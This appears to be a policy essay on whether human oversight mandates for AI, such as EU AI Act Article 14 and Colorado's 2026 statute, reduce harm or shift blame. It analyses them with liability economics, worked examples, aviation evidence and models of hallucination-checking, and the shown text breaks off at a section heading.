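# Human Oversight Mandates for AI: Real Precaution or Shifted Blame

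## What oversight laws require, and the terms used here

A human oversight mandate is a legal duty to have a person supervise an AI system, with the power to reject its output or stop it. Lawmakers apply such duties mostly to decisions that can deprive someone of a job, a loan, a public benefit or their liberty. The European Union included one in its AI Act of 2024, several US states have passed their own, and some governments impose similar duties on their own agencies. Lawmakers expect the person to catch the machine's mistakes. Critics object that people catch fewer mistakes than lawmakers assume, and then take the blame for a system that others designed and bought.

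A wrongful arrest in Detroit shows the parties to such a failure. Police arrested a Black man solely because a facial recognition system had wrongly matched him to a suspect, as Green recounts in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). It was the first known arrest of its kind in the United States. The three technology companies that produced the system are the makers, which EU law calls "providers" and Colorado law calls "developers". The Detroit Police Department used the system, so it is the user, or "deployer" in both laws. The reviewer is the individual who supervises the system, here the detective, who could have rejected the match but did not. The victim is the arrested man. One person can be both user and reviewer, as when a doctor in sole practice reads a scan with the help of AI.

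All three companies blamed the arrest on the people operating the system. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it. Green concludes that the chief and the vendors bear more of the responsibility than the officers do. That seems right, but the case also supports the view that human oversight can be a real precaution, because the match was plainly wrong and a reviewer who had looked at it properly would have prevented the arrest.

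### The EU AI Act

The AI Act divides the work of oversight between maker and user, but only for "high-risk" systems. These fall into two groups. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces). Annex I lists products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

The European Commission's *Article 14* text requires a maker to design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The maker can build safeguards into the system where technically feasible, specify measures for the user to carry out, or do both. The measures must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. Because a maker can meet part of its duty by writing instructions, it can lawfully pass the work, and the cost of it, to the user. On paper, review supplements good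 design rather than replacing it, because Article 14 directs oversight in particular at risks that persist after the maker has met the Act's other requirements.

The maker must also deliver the system in a form that enables reviewers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when it is wrong;
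- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output; and
- halt it safely, with a "stop" button or something similar.

These are all abilities, and Article 14 doesn't set a share of errors that a reviewer must catch or a minimum time per case. It is especially weak on automation bias. The drafters recognised this bias, the main weakness of human review, but required only that reviewers be kept aware of it. Green cites research in which the bias persisted despite both training and explicit instructions to verify the machine's output.

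Remote biometric identification is subject to a stricter rule. The user may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. But EU or national law can waive the second confirmation in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can do some of the worst damage.

The European Commission's *Article 26* text sets out the user's duties. Users must follow the maker's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They are otherwise free to organise their own staff, so they largely decide how many reviewers to use and how many cases each one handles. Users must monitor the system as it runs. If they have reason to think it presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must tell the maker and the authorities and suspend it. They must keep its automatic logs for at least six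 months and, for Annex III systems, tell people that it makes or helps make decisions about them. Article 26 also forbids police to take a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the output of a biometric search run after the event. An arrest like the one in Detroit would appear to breach that ban, even with the waiver on double-checking. National law and the EU's Product Liability Directive, not either article, determine who compensates a victim.

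None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms both dates. Under the original schedule, every rule in the Act would have applied by August 2027. Lawmakers said they postponed the duties because technical standards and the national bodies that will assess systems were late, and because compliance had become a heavier burden than they expected.

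Systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but makers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The European Union also softened a general duty on staff training, so that makers and users who once had to ensure their staff were literate in AI now have to take measures to support that literacy. The world's best-known oversight mandate will therefore yield little evidence about its effects for several years, and the evidence has to come from places where people have supervised machines for longer.

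### Three kinds of duty, in Canada and the United States

Oversight laws differ most in when they require a person to check the system. A duty to review each decision requires someone to examine every output before it takes effect. A duty to monitor requires someone to watch the system as it runs and step in when it goes wrong. A right to review on request requires a person to review a decision only if someone affected by it asks. The AI Act mostly imposes a duty to monitor, and requires review of each decision only for biometric matches.

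Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds federal agencies, comes closest to a general duty to review each decision. In the 2021 version that Green surveyed, decisions with a high or very high impact require human intervention at specific points, and a human must make the final decision. A 2020 Washington State law similarly requires "meaningful human review" of high-impact government decisions that rely on facial recognition.

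Colorado makes human review available on request under a statute that Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May 2026. It replaces a broader 2024 act that never took effect. When an automated system contributes to an adverse decision in a field such as employment, lending, insurance or health care, the system's user must explain its role in plain language. The person affected can then ask for wrong data to be corrected and for meaningful human review, according to the Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers technology that helps to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual. It excludes calculators, spell-checkers and, more significantly, tools that a person uses solely to summarise, organise or present information for human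 review.

California's privacy regulations have a similar effect through a different mechanism. They give people a right to opt out of automated decisions, but a business doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it offers an appeal to a human reviewer (DLA Piper, 2026). In May, Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI could delay Colorado's law. In late November, Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave 1 January 2027 as the starting date for both states' rules.

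Colorado's statute is unusually direct about who is liable. According to the Taiwanese news report *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026), maker and user share liability in proportion to fault in discrimination suits under state law, and the maker is liable only if the user employed the system as the maker intended and the system materially influenced the decision. Individuals cannot sue under the statute itself (葉, 2026). The attorney general enforces it, and until 2030 a business has 60 days to correct a violation unless it was deliberate or repeated.

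The detailed rules were still in draft in October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for a grace period of at least twelve months and counted human review among the obligations with the highest impact. The Chamber is a business lobby and has reason to stress the burden. The attorney general's office had kept the January date but said that it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", so a user that assigns few people to its reviews in 2027 probably faces little risk of state enforcement at first.

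Review on request takes little work because few people ask for it, but this low uptake is also a problem. Green points out that it puts the burden on people whom a decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the means or knowledge to use the right, and that a remedy can arrive too late. But a reviewer who sees only disputed cases should meet a higher proportion of real errors than one who reviews every case, and so has more reason to stay alert. Which effect matters more depends on how many of the people wronged by a decision know it, and rejected job applicants often don't.

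Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana have also been building frameworks for government AI that include human review, according to *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026). Spatola, a social psychologist, worries that policymakers will confuse human presence with human judgment. A law can fairly easily secure a reviewer's presence by requiring a name and a signature, but it is much harder to require judgment.

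### Green's survey of 41 policies

Green made the most systematic attempt to find out what such policies require of people. He collected 41 documents from around the world that mandate or advise on human oversight of government algorithms: 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about risk-scoring tools in criminal justice and child welfare. He then sorted them by the principle each emphasised.

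Twenty of the policies restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine. Their model is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, and twelve of them give people a right to human intervention afterwards. Fourteen stress human discretion. These include the papers on the risk-scoring tools, whose makers and managers answered public criticism by pointing out that judges and caseworkers could always overrule the score. The remaining seven require human input to be "meaningful". None defines the word precisely, but Green draws three conditions from them: reviewers must have the competence and authority to disagree, understand how the system works, and weigh all the relevant information without relying on the machine. Article 14 of the AI Act, which was still a proposal when he wrote, follows much the same pattern.

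His first objection is that people cannot do what these policies ask. A rule against "solely" automated decisions is easy to satisfy by having a person rubber-stamp them. Even when people have real discretion, he reads the research as showing that they are bad at telling a machine's good outputs from its bad ones. Automation bias produces errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm, and errors of commission, where a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it. Police in London judged computer-generated face matches to be correct at three times the true rate. American judges, by contrast, often overruled risk scores, typically to detain defendants the tool would have released, and they were often harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same score. Explaining the machine's reasoning is a popular remedy, but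 in some experiments it led people to trust wrong recommendations more. The underlying problem is that agencies adopt algorithms because they predict better than staff do, and then ask the same staff to check the predictions.

The second objection is that oversight policies make flawed systems respectable. Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a commercial score of the risk of rearrest, when sentencing. The court worried about errors and bias in the score and relied on judges' discretion to contain them. It upheld the sentence, reasoning that the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular because a score that may never change a sentence is useless, while one that does change sentences raises the court's concerns again. Agencies and vendors benefit from the same ambiguity.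 Austria's employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, then defended it from critics as only a "second opinion" that staff would review. When something goes wrong, those staff get the blame, and Green argues that oversight would have this effect even if it worked. He wants agencies to justify an algorithm publicly before they adopt it.

The two objections are not equally secure. The survey classifies what policies say and does not measure what happened under them, so the objection that reviewers perform poorly relies on other people's experiments and field studies, most of them about prediction tools from before 2022. Those studies do not all agree. Green himself cites an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. He also sets a demanding standard by asking whether people can oversee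 algorithms reliably, since oversight that misses some errors may still be worthwhile. The objection about blame does not depend on error rates in the same way, but it needs its own evidence about who actually bore the blame.

### The question in testable form

Two questions, both answerable with evidence, determine whether a mandate is real precaution or shifted blame: does it reduce expected harm by more than it costs, and does it change who pays for the harm?

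Expected harm is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, added up over all the harms. Write H₀ for the expected harm from a system without the mandate, H₁ for the expected harm with it, and C for the cost of complying, which includes reviewers' wages, their training and the delay to decisions. The mandate is worth having as a precaution if

H₀ − H₁ > C.

H₁ has to include the harm reviewers cause by overturning correct outputs, as the judges in Green's evidence did. It also has to include the effect of any change in the maker's behaviour. If a maker spends less on design because it expects somebody downstream to check the outputs, H₁ can exceed H₀ even though the reviewers catch errors.

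The answer to the second question does not follow from the first. A loss is the same size whether the maker or the user bears it, so shifting it does not change either side of the inequality. It does change who has a reason to take care next time. A mandate can therefore reduce harm, shift cost, or do both.

To answer the first question, it is useful to compare outcomes for similar cases with and without the reviewer, including the cases the reviewer got wrong. Counting overrides is not enough, because a reviewer who rarely disagrees with the machine may be inattentive or may have an excellent machine, and frequent overrides may make outcomes worse. Evidence on the second question comes from court judgments, settlements, fines and disciplinary records.

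## How liability rules divide precaution between maker and user

How far an oversight mandate reduces harm depends on how much care the maker and the user take, which depends partly on who pays when something goes wrong. Liability law has to supply the incentives for care because bargaining between the parties fails to do so for AI. If the maker, the user and everyone the system might harm could bargain freely and with full information, they would agree on the cheapest way to prevent harm and divide the cost. Li, Faure and Havu (2022), in *Liability Rules for AI-Related Harm*, explain that the firms along the supply chain know different amounts about the system, and the victims are often strangers who have no contract with any of them. The man arrested in Detroit, for example, had no chance to negotiate with the companies that made the face-matching software. Economists have a standard model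 of how well liability law supplies these incentives.

### The two-party accident model

Let x be what the maker spends on care, such as design and testing, and y what the user spends, such as reviewers' time. An accident happens with probability p(x, y). This probability falls as either party spends more, but each extra dollar reduces it by less than the one before. If an accident happens, it causes harm L. The best levels of care for society as a whole, x* and y*, minimise the total cost

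x + y + p(x, y)L.

The last term is expected harm, the quantity that a mandate is meant to reduce from H₀ to H₁. To find the minimum, differentiate the total with respect to each party's care and set both results to zero. This gives two first-order conditions:

−(∂p/∂x)L = 1 for the maker, and

−(∂p/∂y)L = 1 for the user.

The maker and the user should each keep spending on precaution until the last dollar reduces expected harm by exactly one dollar. Until then, another dollar of care saves more than it costs. Any further care is wasteful because it costs more than the harm it prevents.

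The two conditions have to hold together because the value of one party's care depends on what the other has done. Design and checking are substitutes when a better design leaves fewer errors for each hour of checking to catch, so y* falls. They can also be complements if, for example, the system flags its low-confidence outputs, which makes each hour of checking more productive, and y* may then rise with x.

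### A worked example

Suppose a firm uses an AI system to make decisions about individuals. For every 1,000 decisions, the basic design makes 20 harmful errors, while a better design makes 5 but costs $60,000 more. Each error that nobody catches costs its victim $10,000. The firm can have its staff review the decisions carefully, which costs $50,000 per 1,000 decisions and catches 60% of the errors, or nominally, which costs $10,000 and catches 10%.

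| Design | Review | Extra design cost | Review cost | Uncaught errors | Harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | None | 0 | 0 | 20 | 200 | 200 |
| Basic | Nominal | 0 | 10 | 18 | 180 | 190 |
| Basic | Careful | 0 | 50 | 8 | 80 | 130 |
| Better | None | 60 | 0 | 5 | 50 | **110** |
| Better | Nominal | 60 | 10 | 4.5 | 45 | 115 |
| Better | Careful | 60 | 50 | 2 | 20 | 130 |

The better design with no review is the cheapest combination, at 110. Careful review costs 50 with either design. It is worthwhile for the basic design, where it prevents 120 of harm, but not for the better design, where it prevents only 30. A law requiring careful review of every decision would therefore pass the test H₀ − H₁ > C for the basic design and fail it for the better one, even though the reviewers are equally skilled.

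Careful review would be worthwhile in this example if each uncaught error cost more than about 16.7. If each error cost 20 instead of 10, the better design would have a total cost of 160 without review and 150 with it, so society would want both the better design and careful review. The example leaves out the harm reviewers do when they overturn correct outputs, which makes review look somewhat better than it is.

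### What each rule leads the parties to do

Without liability or any other pressure to be careful, neither party has a reason to spend anything. The maker sells the basic design, the user reviews nothing, and the victims bear 200.

Strict liability makes a party pay for harm whether or not it was careless. A maker that is strictly liable for all harm minimises x + p(x, y)L, which is the total social cost minus the user's costs, so it meets its own first-order condition. In the example, it chooses the better design because that costs it 110, compared with 200 for the basic one. The user pays for no harm and so does no review, which happens to be the right amount here, and the total is 110. If each error cost 20, however, the total would be 160 when 150 was possible, because the user would have no reason to spend 50 on careful review. The maker could try to require review by contract, but it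 would have to verify that the user was doing it properly.

Strict liability for the user can also produce the better design. With the basic system, a liable user's best option is to review carefully, at a cost of 130. With the better system, it would review nothing and expect to pay 50 in damages, so it is willing to pay up to 80 extra for the better design. That design costs only 60 extra to make, and competing makers will supply it at that price, so the total is again 110. Hay and Spier (2005), in *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, proved that when users can pay in full for the harm they cause, making them alone liable leads to the best design, level of care and level of sales. Their proof assumes a competitive market and buyers who can see how safe a product is before buying it. The result can fail if buyers cannot judge quality or, as in the model of Obidzinski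 and Oytana (2025), overrate it.

Splitting liability in fixed proportions can leave both maker and user taking too little precaution. Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, work through a case in which the maker always pays a share s of the harm and the user pays the rest. The maker then minimises x + s·p(x, y)L, which gives the condition −(∂p/∂x)sL = 1. With a half share, it stops spending when its last dollar prevents two dollars of harm, and the user stops too early for the same reason. They assume that price plays no part, which suits the old aircraft they were studying. If the user is buying a new system and can see its quality, Hay and Spier's analysis implies that the price will correct the maker's incentive, because the buyer and seller together still face the whole loss. The user would still have too little incentive to check the system after the sale.

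Negligence avoids this dilution. Under a negligence rule, a court sets a standard of due care, and a party pays for harm only if it fell short. If the court sets the maker's standard at x*, a maker that meets it spends only x*, while one that spends less must also pay for the harm, for a total of x + p(x, y*)L. That total is at least x* + p(x*, y*)L, because x* minimises it, so it is higher than x* alone and the maker meets the standard. Some harm still occurs, and if the law makes the user pay for it, the user minimises y + p(x*, y)L and chooses y*, so both parties take the right amount of care. The reverse arrangement, in which the maker is strictly liable unless the user was negligent, has the same result.

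Shared fault, which lawyers call comparative negligence, divides the loss according to blame when both parties were careless. Unlike under a fixed split, a party can avoid its share by meeting its standard of care. If only one party falls short, that party pays for the whole loss. Each therefore has a full incentive to take due care, and in theory the formula for dividing blame is never used. Colorado's rule for discrimination suits is closer to this than to a fixed split. The economist John Prather Brown established these results in 1973 for an injurer and a victim who can each take precautions, and *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) sets them out. They also apply to a maker and a user if the user, like the victim, bears whatever loss the maker does not.

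| Rule | Resulting choice | Total cost | Who bears the remaining harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | Basic design, no review | 200 | Victims (200) |
| Maker strictly liable | Better design, no review | 110 | Maker (50) |
| User strictly liable and able to see quality | Better design, no review | 110 | User (50) |
| Maker liable only if negligent | Better design, no review | 110 | Victims (50) |

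The last three rules lead to the same precautions, so a law that replaced one with another would shift a loss of 50 between the parties without preventing any errors.

Under strict liability, though, a court needs only to measure the harm, while under negligence it must also determine how much care was worth taking and how much the party took. Shavell notes that a negligence standard cannot influence precautions courts cannot observe, such as how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror, whereas strict liability can. A reviewer's attention is just as hard for a court to observe. Li and colleagues add that AI may increase the number of accidents in which everyone behaved properly. In those cases the victim recovers nothing under negligence, and the important question is who bears the residual liability.

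### How much people use the system

So far the number of decisions has been fixed at 1,000, but liability also affects how widely firms use a system, which economists call the activity level. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, showed that the two rules affect this level differently. Under negligence, a taxi driver who takes due care owes nothing, so fares do not include the cost of the accidents that careful driving still causes. Fares are too low, people take too many taxis, and more pedestrians get hurt. Under strict liability, fares cover those accidents and demand falls to the right level.

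The same thing happens in the example if automating a batch of 1,000 decisions is worth 80 to a firm. If the maker is liable only for negligence and the user is not liable at all, the firm pays 60 for the better design and gains 20. But the victims lose 50, so society is worse off by 30. Under strict liability for either party, the firm would face the full cost of 110 and wouldn't automate. Every system in use would meet the legal standard of care under both rules, but only strict liability would discourage this use.

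Shavell also proved that when victims choose their exposure too, no rule based only on the parties' care and the harm done can lead both injurers and victims to the right level of activity. Each side would have to bear the whole loss to limit its activity properly, and a liability rule can't make both do so. The law therefore has to decide whose activity is more important to limit. People can walk less beside busy roads, but they can hardly apply for fewer jobs or loans because an algorithm might reject them wrongly. That favours strict liability for automated decisions about individuals.

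The case for giving the maker a larger share of liability is weaker where wider use would do good. Obidzinski and Oytana (2024) find that a larger share can correct a maker's tendency to invest too little in an autonomous system, but may also slow the technology's spread. Slower spread is desirable in the case of the firm that gains 20 by imposing a loss of 50, but not if the system replaces staff who make more mistakes and whose employer seldom pays for those mistakes.

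### Users who cannot pay, or seldom have to

Liability deters a party only to the extent that the party expects to pay. Economists call a party judgment-proof if it is too poor to cover the harm it may cause. Suppose the user in the example is liable but can pay only 3 of the 10 that each error costs. Its expected costs are 60 with the basic design and no review, 74 with careful review, and 75 with the better design. It therefore buys the basic system and reviews nothing, just as it would without liability, and society bears the full cost of 200.

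A large bank or hospital is unlikely to be that poor. But Hay and Spier point out that a wealthy user behaves much the same way if victims seldom hold it responsible. In the example, the user buys the better design only if it expects to pay more than 4 per error, or 40% of the harm. Because many rejected job applicants never learn of a mistake, an employer may reasonably expect to pay for far less than 40% of the harm. For many automated decisions, this is probably a more serious problem than bankruptcy.

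Hay and Spier's remedy is to hold the user liable first, as far as it can pay, and to make the maker cover the shortfall. They show that this is the best strict liability rule when all users are alike. In the example, the maker would owe 7 per error. It would have to charge 140 for the basic system, and the user would expect to pay another 60 in damages, for a total of 200. The better system would sell for 95, which covers 60 for the design and 35 for the maker's expected damages. The user would expect to pay another 15, for a total of 110, and so would choose the better system. But because the user would pay only 3 for each error it missed, it would still have too little reason to review when review was worthwhile. The remedy therefore restores the maker's care fully but the user's only partly. It also deals with uncertain enforcement only if victims who cannot pursue the user can pursue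 the maker, and victims who don't know of the error will pursue neither.

The remedy can go badly wrong when users differ. Hay and Spier describe a product that costs $10 to make. Some 99% of buyers do no harm and value it at $12.99. The other 1% each cause $300 of harm, cannot pay for it, and value the product at $310.01. If the maker has to cover the harm and cannot tell the buyers apart, it must charge everyone $13, a cent more than the harmless buyers will pay. They leave, the price rises to $310, and only the dangerous buyers remain. Makers of guns and lawnmowers, two of the products Hay and Spier discuss, know little about what happens after a sale. A company that runs its AI system as an online service can see how each customer uses it and can charge careless customers more or drop them, so this objection should be weaker for AI sold that way.

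The basic model also ignores the cost of lawsuits. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) report that transferring a dollar to the victim of a product accident takes more than a dollar in legal expenses on average. At that rate, the 50 of harm remaining under strict liability would add at least 50 in legal costs, bringing the total above 160. That is still less than the 200 society bears without liability, but much of the gain would be lost. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that product liability is often not worth its cost, especially where market forces and regulation already keep products safe. Their argument concerns harm to a maker's own customers, who can take their business elsewhere. Market forces give much less protection to a stranger misidentified by police software, who is not a customer.

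### Evidence from small aircraft

The model assumes that people adjust their care when liability moves. A change in American aviation law allowed economists to test this for users. By the early 1990s, lawsuits had badly damaged the makers of small private planes, who could be sued over aircraft they had built decades earlier. Cessna and Beech had stopped production and Piper had gone bankrupt. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 barred product liability claims against the makers of small planes more than 18 years old, so the owners and pilots of those planes had to bear more of the loss from a crash themselves.

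Helland and Tabarrok used the 18-year cut-off to estimate how pilots and owners responded in the published version of *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012). In *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (Marginal Revolution, 2013), Tabarrok writes that accidents fell by about 13.6% and attributes most of the fall to modest reductions in flying and to safer flying. Owners retired older planes and took fewer night flights, and pilots wore seat belts and filed flight plans more often.

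The 2008 version describes the method in detail and gives slightly lower estimates. Helland and Tabarrok drew a sample of 20,000 aircraft from federal records covering 1982 to 2003. They first compared planes over and under 18 years old before and after the law, allowing for age, model and year of manufacture, and found that accidents fell by 11.2%. They then looked only at the years after 1994, when planes were still losing coverage as they turned 18, and found a fall of 11.6%. As a check, they repeated the analysis as if Congress had passed the law in 1987 and found no effect. A narrower comparison of 17-year-old with 19-year-old planes gave a fall of about 15%, but that estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance.

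The evidence on how pilots achieved this is more mixed. In the 2008 version, the share of planes in active use fell by about 5% and night flying fell by 67%. However, night flights had made up only about 13% of flying hours, and the survey covered just two years after the law. Average hours flown per plane also fell, but the drop was not statistically significant in Helland and Tabarrok's preferred models. Safety habits were harder to measure because the records described them only for planes that had crashed. Helland and Tabarrok therefore looked at crashes that investigators blamed on weather alone, because these should affect careful and careless pilots more evenly. Among those planes, recent inspections had become 14.5% more common.

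They also estimated in 2008 that the law prevented roughly 150 accidents and 58 deaths a year. The death estimate is doubtful because it assumes that fatal accidents fell in proportion to the rest, while the same paper showed a decline only in minor accidents. The published version did show a decline in major accidents that did not involve mechanical failure.

The study can isolate the users' response because the makers had designed and built the planes at least 18 years before the exemption took effect. The makers' precaution, x, was therefore fixed, and any change in accidents had to come from the users' precaution, y. For the same reason, the study provides no evidence about new designs. When a law moves liability from makers to users before the product exists, users take more care and makers may take less, and Helland and Tabarrok's model does not predict whether accidents will rise or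 fall. They also warn that flying is heavily regulated and that pilots have unusually good information about safety.

Pilots also differ from most users of AI because they often die in the crash themselves. They became more careful when they lost the right to compensation, even though their lives were already at risk. When an employer or a police force uses AI, any harm falls on other people, and the user loses money only if a victim's claim succeeds. The study therefore supports making users bear some of the cost of harm, but it doesn't follow that they should bear all of it.

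### A laboratory test with makers as well as users

Boun My, Jacob and Lefebvre (2024), in *AI devices and liability*, tested both sides of the market in one experiment with three roles: a scientist who provides the AI, a producer who builds it into a device, and a consumer who decides whether to buy it. The device can cause an accident. The consumer can also act to control the risk if the device is semi-autonomous, but not if it is fully autonomous. The experimenters varied how the three shared liability and observed what each did.

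In the laboratory experiment, making the scientist and the producer liable reduced their misconduct, and making the consumer liable led consumers to do more to control the risk. Both results match the model, and the first provides evidence about makers that the aircraft study could not. Because participants had no engineering department to run or reputation to protect, the experiment is better evidence for the direction of these effects than for their size in a real market.

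Consumers were also less inclined to buy a fully autonomous device. Boun My and colleagues conclude that the producer should remain liable, especially when the device is fully autonomous, because this gives buyers confidence in it. Obidzinski and Oytana expect maker liability to slow adoption, whereas in this study it encourages people to buy. Both can be true if liability raises a system's price and also reassures buyers that it is safe. The reassurance should matter most to buyers who cannot judge the system's quality.

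## When making the user liable weakens the maker's care

Hay and Spier argue for making users liable on the assumption that buyers can tell which systems are safer. Two recent models relax this assumption. In one, the user cannot see the system's quality but correctly predicts what the maker will do. In the other, she sees quality improve or decline but always overestimates it.

### When the user cannot see quality

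*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) models an expert, such as a doctor or lawyer, who consults generative AI before making a decision. The expert is both user and reviewer. She chooses between a safe option, which is worth nothing to her, and a risky one, such as performing surgery or taking a case to trial, which is worth V. With probability q, circumstances are bad, and the risky option causes harm H to someone else and a loss d to the expert. This loss includes the damage to her reputation and her concern for the victim.

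The AI gives the expert a favourable or unfavourable signal about the risky option. With probability ρ, the system's reliability, the signal comes from sound information and is correct. Otherwise the system hallucinates a plausible answer from false information, and its signal is correct half the time. The signal is therefore correct with probability (1 + ρ)/2. The expert can check it at a cost of k. A check exposes a hallucination with probability m and never raises a false alarm.

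De Chiara and colleagues illustrate the model with V = 4, d = 4, H = 20, q = 0.3, m = 0.8 and k = 0.2. Suppose the expert is liable for the harm. If she took the risky option with no information, she would expect to lose

A = q(H + d) − V = 7.2 − 4 = 3.2,

so she would choose the safe one. An unfavourable signal only confirms that choice, so she has no reason to check it. A favourable signal may be worth checking, because exposing a hallucination puts her back in the position of knowing nothing and so saves her 3.2.

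Checking a favourable signal is better than trusting it as long as

ρ ≤ (mA − k) / (mA − k + 2(1 − q)k) = 2.36/2.64 ≈ 0.89,

and better than ignoring it and playing safe as long as

ρ ≥ ((1 − m)A + k) / ((1 − m)A + k + 2(1 − q)(V − k)) = 0.84/6.16 ≈ 0.14.

A liable expert therefore checks only when reliability lies between about 0.14 and 0.89. Above that range, the signal is correct at least about 95% of the time, and hallucinations are too rare to be worth looking for. Below it, the signal is so poor that acting on it is too risky even after it passes a check. At a reliability of 0.5, trusting favourable signals without checking them is worth 0.6 per case on average, while checking them first is worth 1.12.

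The expert bears every consequence of her decision, so she checks exactly when society would want her to, given how reliable the system is. But her liability gives the maker no reason to improve the system. The maker starts from a publicly known baseline reliability, ρ₀, and can pay to raise reliability above it. The expert sees the price and the baseline but not the improvement, because training data and design are usually trade secrets. The maker receives the agreed price whether or not it has invested, and owes nothing if the system causes harm, so it invests nothing. The expert foresees this and pays only for a baseline system. If she could see the improvement, she would pay for it, and user liability would again lead both parties to take the right amount of care.

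Making the maker liable has the opposite effects. Greater reliability now reduces the damages the maker expects to pay, so it invests until the marginal cost of reliability reaches qH/2, which is 3 in the illustration. That is still too little, because the maker ignores the benefit to the expert, who cannot see it and so will not pay for it. The expert stops checking and follows every favourable signal, because if the risky option goes wrong, the 4 she loses in reputation is offset by the 4 she gained from taking it.

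De Chiara and colleagues prove that user liability can be the better rule only if it leads the user to check, and that maker liability is always better once the AI's baseline reliability, ρ₀, is high enough. Their illustration assumes that raising reliability by Δ costs 5[Δ(1 + ρ₀)]². From a baseline of 0.5, a liable maker would raise reliability to 0.63, for a net benefit to society of 0.99 per case, compared with 1.12 under user liability. From a baseline of 0.7, maker liability is slightly better, with a net benefit of 1.78 compared with 1.74. The two rules are equally good at a baseline of about 0.65. Between 0.65 and 0.89, a liable expert would still check, but her checking is worth less than the investment a liable maker would make.

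These numbers are illustrative, so the thresholds don't describe any real system. More generally, the best rule can change as the technology improves. It can presumably also differ between tasks, since a system may be reliable at one and poor at another. When the risky option is worth taking even without advice (in the illustration, when q is at most one in six), maker liability is always better, because the expert makes the same choices under either rule but only a liable maker invests.

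### When better checking leads to a worse system

Oversight laws include requirements, such as training, that are meant to make reviewers more effective. In this model, a higher detection rate, m, can reduce the maker's investment in reliability. If a liable maker expects the expert to check, it pays only for the hallucinations she misses. Its benefit from extra reliability falls from qH/2 to (1 − m)qH/2, or from 3 to 0.6 with the same numbers. Some reduction in investment is desirable, because good checking is a substitute for a good system. But De Chiara and colleagues show that a higher m can also lead the maker to choose low reliability when high reliability would be better for society.

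This can happen only if the expert checks even when the maker pays the damages, so she must have a lot to lose herself. With the other numbers unchanged, d would have to exceed about 14 instead of 4. That might be true of a surgeon whose name is attached to the result, but probably not of a clerk who reviews benefit claims anonymously.

A strong concern for reputation has other odd effects when the maker is liable. Some experts check too much, because they use systems so unreliable that a fully liable expert would not act on them. Others take too few risks. An expert who is not liable may decide that checking is not worth the effort, and then avoid the risky option because an unchecked mistake would damage her reputation. A liable expert would have checked the signal and, if it passed, taken the risky option.

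### Hidden quality in the worked example

In the running example, where amounts are in thousands of dollars per 1,000 decisions, the total cost under user liability rises from 110 to 130 when quality is hidden. The maker saves 60 by supplying the basic design, and it loses no sales because buyers cannot tell the difference. The user expects the basic design and reviews carefully, which costs 50 and still leaves 80 in harm. If the maker were liable instead, it would supply the better design and the total would return to 110.

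That ranking depends on what the better design costs. If it cost more than 80 extra instead of 60, the total under maker liability would exceed 130. User liability would then be the cheaper rule because, as De Chiara and colleagues argue, it gets the user to review.

Most users can judge quality to some extent. A bank can test a lending system on old applications before buying it, and a maker that sells subscriptions may lose customers if its system keeps causing expensive claims. The model leaves out the risk of losing customers because it has only one maker and one sale. The AI Act requires that reviewers be able to understand what a system can and cannot do, which should also make quality easier to judge. Judging quality is harder for small users and when errors are rare, since a short trial may not reveal an error that occurs once in several thousand decisions.

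Contracts can make the problem worse. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, drafted a model bill that would treat the most advanced AI models as products and their developers as manufacturers. The bill states that these developers routinely use contracts to pass liability to businesses with limited ability to test the model. This is a legislative finding written to support a change in the law, so it is weak evidence of how common such contracts are. Where such contracts exist, they create the conditions in which user liability works worst.

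Some makers have taken on liability that would otherwise fall on users. In 2023 Microsoft promised to protect paying customers who were sued for copyright infringement over material its AI had generated. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that such a promise can commit the maker to investing in avoiding infringement, because the maker will pay if it doesn't. A maker with a good system can therefore use the promise to reassure buyers who cannot inspect the system.

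### When the user overrates quality

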